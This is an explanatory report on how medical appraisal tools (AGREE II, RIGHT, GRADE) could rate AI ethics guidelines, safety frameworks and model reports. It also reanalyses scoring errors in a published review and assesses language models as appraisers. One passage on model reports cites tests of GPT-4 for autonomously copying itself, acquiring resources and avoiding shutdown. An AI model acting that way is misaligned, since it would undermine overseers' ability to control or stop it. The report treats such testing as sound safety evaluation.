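# Appraising the evidence behind AI safety and ethics frameworks

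## What medical appraisal tools measure, and the AI documents they might rate

Guideline appraisal means judging how carefully a set of recommendations was developed and how far readers can trust the evidence behind it. Medicine has had standard tools for this since the early 2000s. Artificial intelligence now has many documents that might need the same treatment: ethical principles from governments and professional associations, company policies on severe risks, and reports on how new models performed in tests. These documents recommend actions or state that some risk is low, but the field has no settled method for checking how well-founded they are.

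The medical tools are a natural place to start. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied two of them to 36 documents about AI in medicine, a small part of the field. But medical researchers built these tools for their own purposes, so it helps to know what each one measures before applying it to a company's safety policy.

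### Why medicine appraises its guidelines

A clinical practice guideline recommends how to care for a particular group of patients. Under the US Institute of Medicine's definition, the recommendations should draw on a systematic review (a repeatable search for all the relevant studies) and on an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Many guidelines fall short of this, and the review *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* links the variation in their quality to recommendations that are often inconsistent with one another.

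Bad guidelines have hurt people. *GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. For a decade, medical organisations recommended that doctors encourage women to take it after menopause, mainly because they believed it protected the heart. That belief came from observational studies, which compare people who happen to have had a treatment with people who haven't, and the studies had conflicting results. Randomised trials later found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and possibly an increase.

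In a second case, the US Food and Drug Administration licensed two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with sudden death. This was only indirect evidence about deaths. A later randomised trial showed that both drugs increased the risk of sudden death, and Guyatt and colleagues think that proper attention to the weakness of the original evidence would have saved thousands of lives. Experts have also made the opposite mistake, taking about ten years to catch up with good trials showing that clot-dissolving drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack.

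It is tempting to describe all of this as "bad guidelines" and leave it there, but a guideline can go wrong in several places. A committee might search the literature thoroughly, report everything honestly and still find only weak studies. Another might have excellent trials to hand and summarise them carelessly. And even a careful summary of excellent trials may not support the advice, for instance because patients differ in how they feel about the side effects. So there are three questions to ask:

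1. Did the authors make the document carefully?
2. Is the evidence behind it trustworthy?
3. Does the advice follow from the evidence?

The AGREE II instrument addresses the first question. The GRADE method addresses the other two and rates each separately. The RIGHT checklist covers only whether a guideline includes the information readers need to judge these questions.

### AGREE II: how carefully did the authors work?

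An international group of guideline developers and researchers released the original AGREE instrument in 2003. A successor group, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium, revised it in 2009 as the *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (AGREE II). A 2013 review found 40 tools for appraising guidelines, and AGREE II is the most widely used.

It has 23 items in six groups, or domains.

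| Domain | Items | What appraisers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | Whether the objectives, the health questions and the population are specific |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Whether the group included the relevant professions, sought the views of the people affected and defined its intended users |
| Rigour of development | 8 | How the authors found, selected and weighed evidence, got from evidence to recommendations, obtained outside review and planned for updates |
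| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Whether the recommendations are specific, the options clear and the key advice easy to find |
| Applicability | 4 | Whether the guideline covers barriers to use, practical tools, resource costs and criteria for monitoring |
| Editorial independence | 2 | Whether the funder influenced the content, and how the group recorded and handled competing interests |

Appraisers rate every item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A 1 means the relevant information is missing or very poorly reported. A 7 means the reporting is exceptional and meets all the criteria the user's manual lists for that item. The manual doesn't define scores 2 to 6, so appraisers have to use judgment.

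Rigour of development is the largest domain and the one that matters most for questions about evidence. To score well on its first item, a guideline must list the databases searched, the dates covered and the search terms used, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search. The next items cover, in order, the criteria for including studies, the strengths and limitations of the evidence found, the method for reaching recommendations (such as a vote or a formal consensus procedure), and the weighing of benefits against harms.

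Under the twelfth item, each recommendation should be explicitly linked to its supporting evidence. If a recommendation comes from the group's opinion because evidence is lacking, the group should say so openly. The last two items in the domain cover review by experts who had no part in writing the guideline, and a procedure for updating it.

The scale measures reporting, so a committee that ran an excellent search but never described it would get a 1 on that item. To make this fairer, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium asks appraisers to look for technical reports, methods manuals and policy statements that may be separate from the guideline, and to count those too. The same advice would apply when appraising AI companies, which tend to spread their reasoning over several documents.

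#### Turning ratings into a score

The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* recommends at least two appraisers for each guideline, and preferably four. To get a domain score, they add up all their ratings for the items in that domain and place the total on a scale running from the lowest possible total to the highest:

**Scaled score = (obtained − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100%**

Suppose four appraisers rate the eight rigour items. If everyone gave every item a 1, the total would be 4 × 8 × 1 = 32. If everyone gave every item a 7, it would be 4 × 8 × 7 = 224. Say the ratings actually come to 108. Then:

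(108 − 32) / (224 − 32) = 76 / 192 = 39.6%

Subtracting the minimum matters because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0. Dividing 108 by 224 would give 48%, and by the same method a guideline with no information about its methods would still score 14%. A score of 39.6% is poor but not extreme. The median rigour score in *Quality of osteoporosis management guidelines produced in China* was 38%.

Very different item ratings can produce the same percentage. In the example, each appraiser gave 27 points on average, which is about 3.4 per item, so every part of the process may have been mediocre. But three 7s, one 2 and four 1s also add up to 27. That could be a guideline with excellent outside review, a clear plan for updates and a full account of benefits and harms, but almost no information about where its evidence came from. Anyone using AGREE II to find out what is wrong with a document should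 look at the item ratings.

The percentage can also hide disagreement between appraisers. In the manual's worked example, four appraisers rate the three items on scope and purpose, and their totals are 17, 19, 9 and 8. The combined total can range from 12 to 84, so their sum of 53 gives a scaled score of 57%. Scaled individually, the first two appraisers' totals would give 78% and 89%, and the other two 33% and 28%. Studies therefore usually report inter-rater agreement alongside the scores. Wang and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which comes close to 1 when differences between documents account for nearly all the variation in the ratings, and treated values above 0.7 as strong agreement. The AGREE Research Trust also allows appraisers to discuss their differences and agree on a consensus score.

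The Consortium set no pass mark, so users choose their own, and they do so in different ways. *BETTER LIFE- guidelines for chronic disease preventive care* first checked each guideline on only two rigour items, the search for evidence and the link from evidence to recommendations. Both reviewers had to give a guideline at least 4 out of 7 on each item before they assessed it on all 23. The Consortium also warns against merging the six domain scores into one number, since a very clear guideline can be badly researched. At the end, appraisers rate the guideline's overall quality and state whether they would recommend using it. They make both judgments afresh, without a formula.

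There is no "not applicable" option, which will matter for AI documents. Appraisers who think an item doesn't fit can skip it and adjust the minimum and maximum possible scores, or rate it 1 and explain why. They should choose between these in advance, and the Consortium discourages skipping. If every appraiser gives a 1 to two of the eight rigour items because they seem out of place, the domain score can't exceed 75%.

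AGREE II's biggest limitation, which the Consortium itself states, is that it does not assess whether recommendations are clinically valid. A flawless development process can still produce bad advice, and a guideline based on very poor evidence can get full marks for describing that evidence's limitations.

### RIGHT: did the authors report what readers need?

RIGHT (Reporting Items for Practice Guidelines in Healthcare) is a checklist of 22 items, some with several parts, for a total of 35 sub-items. The items fall into seven groups: basic information, background, evidence, recommendations, review and quality assurance, funding and interests, and other information. Among other things, authors should report how certain their evidence is.

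Wang and colleagues scored each sub-item yes or no and divided the number of yeses by 35, so a guideline that reported 21 of the 35 would get 60%. This is cruder than AGREE II, because one sentence about funding counts the same as a full page. But raters can agree more easily, because whether a document names its funder is a matter of fact, while a score from 1 to 7 for how well it describes its consensus process is a matter of judgment.

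### GRADE: how certain is the evidence?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) began in 2000, when an informal group set out to fix the confusing mixture of grading systems in health care. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017), more than 100 organisations officially endorse it.

GRADE rates the whole body of evidence on one *outcome*, rather than a whole guideline or a single study. Raters begin with a question that specifies a population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For example, in adults with an irregular heartbeat, do blood thinners reduce strokes compared with no blood thinners? Each outcome gets its own rating because the evidence on strokes may be strong while the evidence on bleeding is weak. If raters need one overall rating, they usually take the lowest among the outcomes critical to the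 decision.

GRADE has four levels of certainty. High certainty means that raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate. Moderate means that they think the true effect is probably close to the estimate, low means that it might be markedly different, and very low means that it probably is. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* gives a more exact definition, in which certainty is about whether the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a given range. This definition is useful for safety questions because people often need to know only whether a risk falls below a threshold, not its precise size.

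#### Where ratings start, and what lowers them

Evidence from randomised controlled trials starts with a high rating. These trials assign treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Evidence from observational studies starts with a low rating, because people who take a treatment tend to differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for the differences.

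From there, raters can take off one or two levels for each of five reasons.

*Risk of bias* covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. For example, patients may have known which treatment they were getting, or many may have dropped out. If a flaw would have shrunk the effect but the study still found a sizeable one, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, see no reason to lower the rating.

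*Inconsistency* means that studies of the same question have different results that nobody can explain. *Imprecision* means that the estimate is too uncertain to act on. Raters check whether they would make the same decision at both ends of the 95% confidence interval, and lower the certainty rating if they would not.

*Indirectness* can mean that the researchers studied different patients from the ones the advice is for, tested a different version of the treatment, or measured a stand-in for the outcome that people care about. The heartbeat drugs had the last of these problems, because regulators looked at heart rhythm and hoped that it would predict deaths.

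*Publication bias* is especially hard to rate because raters have to guess about studies they can't see. *Core GRADE 4* describes a study of 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, nearly all the published trials looked positive. Guyatt and colleagues therefore advise suspecting publication bias when the available studies are all small and industry paid for most or all of them.

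A case series, in which every participant gets the treatment and there is no comparison group, almost always provides evidence of very low certainty. Expert reports of clinical experience should also be rated very low. The exception is harms that can only happen to people who have the treatment. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, doctors recorded bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. People rarely suffer either spontaneously in a given month, so a comparison group would have added very little, and the study provides high-certainty evidence without one.

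#### What raises them

Three things can raise the rating of observational evidence. The first is a very large effect, since hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain it. As a rule of thumb, *Core GRADE 4* suggests considering a one-level increase when the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and a two-level increase when it changes the risk more than fivefold. For instance, the odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for those who sleep on their backs. This evidence starts at low because the studies are observational, and the size of the effect raises it to moderate.

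The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the cause brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead. Several studies once found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but this was because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. The third is that any remaining bias would have worked against the finding, so the true effect is, if anything, larger than it looks. *Core GRADE 4*, part of a simplified version of the method, keeps only the first two.

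BMJ Best Practice states that GRADE is subjective, and that two people could reasonably reach different ratings from the same evidence. But the steps behind each rating are visible, so if one rater took off a level for indirectness and another did not, they know exactly what they disagree about.

#### From evidence to advice

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A recommendation can be for or against an action, and either strong or conditional (older papers use "weak"). A strong recommendation suggests that nearly everyone who understood the situation would make that choice, while a conditional one means that well-informed people would differ in their choices. The strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance between benefits and harms, how much people's values vary, and whether the action is a sensible use of resources.

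So the strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of the evidence. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of patients deciding whether to stay on warfarin, a blood thinner, long term after an unexplained clot. Good trials show that warfarin prevents further clots but causes bleeding and is a nuisance to take. Patients weigh these effects differently, so high-certainty evidence supports only a weak recommendation. The reverse is true of aspirin for children with chickenpox. Only observational studies link it to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, but paracetamol relieves pain and fever about as well. Since almost nothing is lost by avoiding aspirin, a strong recommendation against it is reasonable despite the low certainty.

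AGREE II and GRADE overlap where appraisers rate how well a guideline describes the strengths and limitations of its evidence. The AGREE II manual lists GRADE among the methods the guideline's authors might have used for this. A guideline therefore scores higher if its authors graded their evidence, but the appraisers don't regrade it.

### Three kinds of AI document

The AI documents one might rate with these tools differ in who writes them, whom they address, and whether they make recommendations or claims.

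**AI ethics guidelines** recommend how people should build or use AI, and usually organise the advice around principles. A typical example is *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission. It is voluntary guidance for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems, and its seven requirements include human oversight, privacy and accountability. Of the three kinds of document, this is the closest to a clinical guideline, since a group of experts is advising other people on what to do. However, advice such as "make sure that humans can oversee the system" is much more general than "give amoxicillin for seven days", and it is harder to work out what evidence would count for or against it.

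**AI safety frameworks** are policies in which a company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say these policies usually have four components. The company works out how its systems could lead to catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It tests its models for the relevant abilities in dangerous-capability evaluations. It specifies which safeguards it needs at each level of ability. It also describes how it will hold itself to these commitments.

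OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, illustrates the kind of commitment found in such documents. The company sorted risks into levels, and if a deployed model's capabilities went above "Medium", the company was to add safeguards that brought the risk back down to "Medium". The policy is mostly addressed to OpenAI's own staff, but the company publishes it so that outsiders can hold it to its commitments. There is no common standard for acceptable risk, and as Alaga and colleagues point out, each developer sets its own threshold.

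Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and a smaller company, Magic, in July. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, turned the habit of a few companies into something like an industry norm. Alaga and colleagues count 13 signatories that did not already have a framework and promised to produce one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

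The commitments are intended to ensure that companies manage the risks of their most advanced models effectively, are accountable for doing so, and make their approach suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments. The signatories also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. How much this promise means depends on where a company sets the thresholds and how well it can tell when a model has reached one, which are both questions about evidence.

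**Model reports**, which companies also call system cards or model cards, accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Customers, researchers, regulators and the public read them. They contain few recommendations but do contain safety claims, which are checkable statements that a model, safeguard or policy keeps some risk low. In the March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI reported that preliminary tests had found the model ineffective at autonomously copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had run those tests on an earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released. A GRADE rater would recognise that difference as a form of indirectness.

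AGREE II suits ethics guidelines best. It suits safety frameworks less well because they are largely about how an organisation should run itself, and the AGREE Next Steps Consortium notes that it did not design the instrument for such guidance in health care organisations. Several AGREE II questions still apply to safety frameworks, such as whether a framework links each threshold to evidence or had outside review, but a low score could reflect the tool's poor fit as easily as careless work.

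GRADE's rating of certainty is the useful part for model reports. A safety claim has something like an outcome (people don't manage to build weapons with the model's help), and the company's tests are the body of evidence. GRADE's rules still need some adapting, because many tests of AI models have no comparison group, and a test of what a model can do is only a stand-in for what people will do with it. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues described efforts to link such tests to real-world abilities as "still nascent".

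The GRADE Working Group sets strict conditions for claiming to have used its method. Raters must consider all eight reasons for moving a rating up or down, rate every important outcome, including both benefits and harms, and present the results in evidence tables, which should be based on systematic reviews. The group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches". Hardly any published evidence on AI safety could meet those conditions today. Someone who applies GRADE's questions to a model report is borrowing its reasoning and shouldn't present the result as an official GRADE rating.

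## AGREE II applied to guidelines on AI in medicine

At least three teams have used AGREE II to rate guidance on AI in medicine. Wang and colleagues made the broadest attempt, rating 36 documents that range from instructions for labelling liver scans to the World Health Organization's advice on AI ethics. Most of these documents state their recommendations clearly, but few give much evidence for them. Wang and colleagues' paper contains an arithmetic error that seems to inflate many of the scores, which matters when comparing them with scores for ordinary clinical guidelines.

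### Clear advice with little evidence behind it

Wang and colleagues searched seven databases for guidance in English or Chinese, up to April 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. From 12,874 records they kept 19 guidelines, 14 consensus statements and 3 standards. Fourteen of these documents covered collecting and labelling medical data for AI systems. Nine covered the screening, diagnosis or treatment of particular diseases, five covered medical imaging, five covered ethics and governance, and three covered how researchers should report on AI tools.

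Four of the authors rated every document independently. Overall scores averaged 4.0 out of 7 and ranged from 2.2 to 5.5, and the appraisers approved only five of the 36 documents without changes. The documents reported an average of 49.4% of the RIGHT sub-items, or about 17 of the 35.

Rigour of development was the weakest AGREE II domain, at 39.8%. Only six documents described both a thorough search and the criteria for choosing evidence, and only five reported a review by outside experts. Twenty documents didn't cover the strengths and limitations of their evidence.

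The RIGHT results point to the same gap. All 36 documents stated their aims, but fewer than 10% described a method for assessing the certainty of the evidence, and fewer than 10% gave the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence for it (at most three documents in each case). Readers of the rest could see what was recommended, but usually couldn't tell whether a given recommendation came from several good trials or from a discussion among colleagues.

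The five documents on ethics and governance averaged 3.7 overall. Their rigour score was 40.9%, close to the average for the whole set, while their clarity score of 93.6% was the highest of any group. They reported slightly more of the RIGHT items than average (54.9%), but scored the lowest of any group on funding and conflicts of interest (20.0%).

Wang and colleagues cite the documents behind each finding, so readers can see how the ethics group did on individual questions. None of the five ethics documents searched thoroughly for evidence (six documents overall did) or discussed its strengths and limitations (20 overall did not). Of the five, only the World Health Organization's guidance explicitly linked its recommendations to evidence, and only that guidance and a set of ethical principles for clinical radiology had outside review.

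Even so, the World Health Organization's guidance is one of the five documents that the appraisers approved without changes. AGREE II leaves this decision to their judgment, so a document can earn full approval without a systematic search for evidence.

### Scores above 100%

Some of the scores in the paper can't be right. The highest score for clarity is 116.7%, and the highest scores in four other domains are also above 100%. The AGREE II formula can't produce a score above 100%, because no document can receive more than the maximum total.

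The impossible scores probably arose because someone forgot to subtract the minimum possible total from the numerator. When four appraisers rate the three clarity items, totals run from 12 to 84, so a perfect document should score (84 − 12) / 72 = 100%. Without the subtraction, it scores 84 / 72 = 116.7%, the figure in the paper. The other impossible scores also match whole-number totals: 106.9% is 77 / 72, 101.4% is 73 / 72, 102.1% is 98 / 96 and 108.3% is 52 / 48. Because each rating runs from 1 to 7, omitting the subtraction adds one sixth, or 16.7 percentage points, in every domain.

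However, the error seems to affect only some documents. It can't affect all of them, because the lowest clarity score is 6.9% and the faulty formula can't give a score below 16.7% (12 / 72, where 12 is the worst possible total).

The overall scores hint at which documents are affected. They appear to be plain averages of the 23 item ratings, which the error wouldn't change. Under the faulty formula, a domain percentage is the average rating divided by 6, so multiplying by 6 recovers the rating. Under the correct formula, recovering it means multiplying by 6 and then adding 1. For the ethics documents, the average of the six domain percentages, weighted by the number of items in each, is 61.8%. Multiplying by 6 gives 3.7, which is the overall score in the paper, while the correct formula would give 4.7. All five ethics documents therefore appear to have inflated domain scores.

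For the nine documents on particular diseases, the same check gives 3.5 without the added 1 and 4.5 with it. The paper reports 4.5, so this group seems unaffected. Across all the groups, the check suggests the error affects 15 or 16 of the 36 documents.

| Domain | All 36 documents: mean (range), as published | Five ethics documents, as published | Five ethics documents, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
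| Scope and purpose | 81.2% (52.8–106.9%) | 88.3% | 71.6% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 51.6% (20.8–101.4%) | 52.5% | 35.8% |
| Rigour of development | 39.8% (11.5–82.8%) | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| Clarity of presentation | 73.0% (6.9–116.7%) | 93.6% | 76.9% |
| Applicability | 57.6% (29.2–102.1%) | 71.9% | 55.2% |
| Editorial independence | 70.9% (8.3–108.3%) | 51.7% | 35.0% |

The recalculated column is reconstructed from published averages and assumes that the overall score is an average of all 23 items. The paper describes it as an average of the six domains, but a straight average of the domains would give the ethics group at least 4.0, not the published 3.7. *Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2023) changed only the funding statement. The paper also has smaller errors. For example, it counts 29 documents without a plan for updates and 8 with one, which makes 37.

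If the reconstruction is right, mean rigour across the 36 documents falls from 39.8% to about 33%. The ethics documents' published rigour score is 8 points below that of the disease documents (48.6%), but their recalculated score is 24 points below, or about half as high. The 53-point gap between clarity and rigour in the ethics group is the same either way, because the error raises all of a document's domain scores by the same amount.

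### Checklists for reporting AI studies

In *Guidelines and standard frameworks for artificial intelligence in medicine*, Shiferaw, Roloff and colleagues (2025) rated a narrower set of documents and found some much higher scores. These were reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what researchers should include in a published study. For example, CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials of AI tools, and DECIDE-AI covers early testing of AI systems in clinics.

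The AGREE II appraisal first covered nine guidelines, of which DECIDE-AI scored highest for rigour, at 79.2%. Two more were added during peer review, and one of these, a checklist for prediction models called TRIPOD+AI, scored slightly higher, at 79.5%. Agreement among the four appraisers ranged from 0.62 to 0.92. The lowest score in any domain was 26.0%, for applicability.

Six of the 11 guidelines scored above 70% for rigour. According to Shiferaw and colleagues, only the developers of these six followed a published standard, in most cases the procedure of the EQUATOR Network, an international initiative that promotes better reporting of health research. The other developers used their own methods or didn't say what method they used. A sample of 11 documents doesn't prove much, but it suggests that developers of AI guidance can achieve good rigour scores when they have a method to follow.

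Two of these checklists, CONSORT-AI and its counterpart for trial plans, SPIRIT-AI, were also among the 36 documents in the earlier review. Shiferaw and colleagues gave them 75.5% and 76% for rigour. If the reconstruction above is right, the group averages in Wang and colleagues imply an average of about 73% for the pair. This is reassuring for AGREE II, since two separate teams of four appraisers reached nearly the same score.

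#### Items that don't fit

Two AGREE II items make little sense for reporting guidelines, which aren't clinical guidelines. Appraisers use item 11 to rate whether the authors considered health benefits, side effects and risks, and item 16 to rate whether they presented the different options for managing the condition. Shiferaw and colleagues set both items to the median value for all appraisers. Under the AGREE II manual, appraisers would instead skip the items or rate them 1.

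If an appraiser gives a 5 to each of the other seven rigour items, skipping item 11 produces a domain score of 67%, setting it to 4 produces 65%, and rating it 1 produces 58%. A difference of several points between two teams may therefore come entirely from how they handled item 11.

Other appraisers have had the same problem. *Guidelines for the use of survivorship care plans*, an appraisal of 16 guidelines, left out the same two items. It also reworded item 12, on the link between recommendations and evidence, because there was so little evidence on these plans. That is understandable, but it makes the appraisal less strict on the question that matters most when evidence is scarce.

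Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, kept all 23 AGREE II items and wrote their own guidance on applying each one to checklists and position statements. After a trial run on three documents, two reviewers rated 16 documents on AI in radiology. The median score was 35.4% for rigour and 86.1% for clarity. They recommended four documents without changes and the other 12 with modifications.

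These scores look closer to those of the 36 documents than to those of the reporting guidelines. One reason may be that Ochman and colleagues considered only radiology-specific guidance, which excluded CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI. Their search ran until October 2025, so low rigour in AI guidance isn't limited to the years before ChatGPT.

### How ordinary clinical guidelines score

A rigour score of 33% or 40% is low, but clinical guidelines often score poorly too. The mean was 43% among 626 clinical guidelines from 1980 to 2007 rated with the original AGREE instrument. *Improvement evident, but still necessary in clinical practice guideline quality* (2017) covered 415 guidelines published between 1992 and 2014 and found that scores increased significantly over time, although some domains remained unsatisfactory. Recent guidelines are therefore a fairer comparison for AI documents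 than old ones.

In the largest recent set, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated 227 guidelines on rehabilitation, such as exercise after a stroke, and found a mean rigour score of 49.3% (*Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*). Scores vary a lot between fields. The mean was 67.6% in *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis*.

| Documents | Rigour | Clarity | Gap |
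|---|---|---|---|
| 36 on AI in medicine (Wang and colleagues), recalculated | about 33% | about 66% | 33 points |
| Five of these, on ethics, recalculated | about 24% | about 77% | 53 points |
| 16 on AI in radiology (Ochman and colleagues), medians | 35.4% | 86.1% | 51 points |
| 626 clinical guidelines, 1980–2007, original AGREE | 43% | 60% | 17 points |
| 227 rehabilitation guidelines (Mao and colleagues) | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23 points |
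| Sepsis guidelines | 67.6% | 91.4% | 24 points |

Clinical guidelines also tend to be clearer than they are rigorous, but the gap is wider for AI documents. Some of the difference comes from how the documents were selected. Mao and colleagues excluded consensus statements without systematic evidence, while Wang and colleagues included 14 consensus statements and 3 standards. A fairer comparison with the rehabilitation guidelines uses only the 19 AI documents that counted as guidelines. Their mean rigour score was 44.1% as published, or about 36% after recalculation, which is still 13 points lower than the rehabilitation score. Mao and colleagues note that high-quality evidence in rehabilitation is often limited, so the field has no obvious advantage over AI in this comparison.

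The two groups differed more sharply in how they handled evidence. About 79% of the rehabilitation guidelines used a system for grading it, and 41% used GRADE. Fewer than 10% of the AI documents described how the authors had assessed the certainty of the evidence. Outside experts reviewed 47% of the rehabilitation guidelines, compared with 14% of the AI documents.

The AI documents did score higher on applicability, at about 51% when recalculated, against 35.9% for rehabilitation. They often covered barriers, resources and how to put their advice into practice.

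A lack of evidence may only partly excuse the guidelines' low rigour scores. Medical AI was young in 2022, and a committee can't review trials that nobody has run, but it could still get a high rigour score by searching carefully and openly reporting that it found almost nothing.

### Language models as appraisers

Rating a guideline takes each appraiser about an hour and a half, so several teams have tried giving the job to language models.

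*Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one above, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 28 guidelines that people had already rated. All were about therapeutic drug monitoring (adjusting doses based on the drug's level in the patient's blood). GPT-4o rated each guideline four times and took about three minutes per guideline.

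GPT-4o's scores were 12.5 points higher than the human appraisers' on average, despite a seemingly good agreement of 0.753. The differences also varied widely. The 95% limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 31 points below the human score to 56 points above it. On average, GPT-4o's scores nearly matched the human scores for clarity but were 22 points higher for stakeholder involvement.

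Agreement can be respectable despite such a large spread, probably because guidelines tend to be strong and weak in the same domains. Nearly all score higher on clarity than on applicability, for example. A rater who picks up this pattern will agree with the experts fairly well, even with large errors on particular scores.

*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) also describes a 2025 test by Wan and colleagues that had worse results. A model's AGREE II scores were between 22 and 60 points higher than human scores, depending on the domain. Scores that are 60 points too high are no use for separating good guidelines from bad.

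Mao and colleagues tried to bring language models' AGREE II ratings closer to those of human experts by giving the models better instructions. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini on 221 rehabilitation guidelines. Given only the AGREE II criteria, the models had agreement of 0.613 and 0.629 with the human experts. The researchers then added a workbook that explains, with examples for each item, what high, low and very low performance look like. Agreement rose to 0.709 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.687 for o1-mini, compared with 0.752 between two human experts. Even with the workbook, the models sometimes cited the wrong sections or were too confident about ambiguous passages.

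The team had originally written the workbook for themselves, because the human appraisers were struggling to agree too. All four had trained with the AGREE II manual and tutorial, but their agreement in the first round ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 across the domains. It was lowest for clarity, where they agreed less than they would have by chance. After they held a consensus meeting and introduced the workbook, agreement was at least 0.84 in every domain.

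This finding is a problem for anyone who treats human scores as the correct answer. Better instructions can make raters more consistent without making them more accurate, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their improved figures reflect consistency within a shared framework rather than independent validation. The finding also casts some doubt on comparisons between teams, since each team may be consistently applying its own reading of the scale.

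All three of these models are well behind the best now available, so the results probably understate what language models can do. A somewhat newer test, *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different scale, which rates studies of medical education. Agreement with human raters on 1,423 articles ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on the domain. No model was best in every domain, and the models again gave more generous ratings than people did on one of the harder questions, whether a study's measurements were valid.

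Models' overly generous scores are a particular problem when rating AI documents. Mao and colleagues suggest that a model without detailed guidance may react to a phrase like "systematic search" without checking whether anyone did one. Companies and standards bodies write polished documents full of such phrases. An average bias of 12.5 points is also about as large as the difference in rigour between AI guidelines and rehabilitation guidelines, so it would be a mistake to compare documents rated by a model with other documents rated by people.

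### Does a high score mean good advice?

Nobody in these appraisals has yet checked whether the advice works. Wang and colleagues say they can't judge whether the recommendations are clinically appropriate, because they didn't evaluate the content.

Carefully developed guidelines may well give better advice, but there is little direct support for using AGREE II scores to judge how good the advice is. Some of AGREE II's developers later created a companion instrument, AGREE-REX, to rate the quality of the recommendations, including whether they take account of patients' values and local resources. When researchers applied a draft version to clinical guidelines, its overall scores correlated only weakly with the AGREE II domains, apart from a modest correlation with applicability. So it is hard to predict even how other appraisers will rate a guideline's recommendations from how well it describes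 its development. AGREE-REX scores are also expert opinions and don't measure results in patients.

Some evidence suggests that guidelines improve health care. *Appraisal Tools for Clinical Practice Guidelines* cites a review of 235 studies, 86.6% of which reported improvements. But the studies were of low quality, and the finding applies to guidelines in general, not specifically to high-scoring ones.

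Some apparent signs of guideline quality are partly circular. Mao and colleagues classed 30 of the 106 rehabilitation guidelines with outside review as high quality, compared with 2 of the 121 without it. But they defined "high quality" by AGREE II scores, and one of the items scored is whether outside experts reviewed the guideline. Organisations that can arrange a review probably also have more money and staff for everything else. The result is useful to someone who wants a higher score, but it doesn't show whether patients will benefit.

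A reporting guideline such as CONSORT-AI works if it leads researchers to publish fuller accounts of their trials, so that doctors can tell which AI tools to trust. CONSORT-AI scored 75.5% for rigour, but Shiferaw and colleagues cite a review of 63 trials of AI tools since 2021 in which only 12 mentioned it. Citation is an imperfect measure of use, because researchers can follow a checklist without citing it, or the reverse. Still, even a carefully developed checklist can't do much good if most of its intended users ignore it.

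Researchers could test this more directly by scoring guidelines from ten or twenty years ago with AGREE II and checking whether later trials overturned fewer of the recommendations in the high-scoring ones. They would have to account for the strength of the original evidence, because otherwise a high score might just identify fields like cardiology, where there were plenty of good trials to summarise. This test would be harder to run for AI guidance, which has few trials and little history.

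AI guidance can also become outdated. An AGREE II score describes a document as it was when it was finished, and the technology may change a lot afterwards. Most of the documents in the 2023 review are about systems that interpret medical images or signals. Only eight of the reviewed documents included any steps for updating. Even if the advice was sound in 2021, a doctor can't assume that it covers a chatbot that summarises patient records or answers questions about symptoms.

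## How AI ethics guidelines use evidence

In the medical appraisals, ethics documents were clear but gave little evidence for their advice. Lack of evidence is not always a fair criticism, since no trial can show that privacy matters. But ethics guidelines also recommend practical steps, such as explaining automated decisions or having a person oversee them, and researchers can test whether those steps work. An appraiser therefore needs to know which parts of an ethics guideline need evidence, and what kind.

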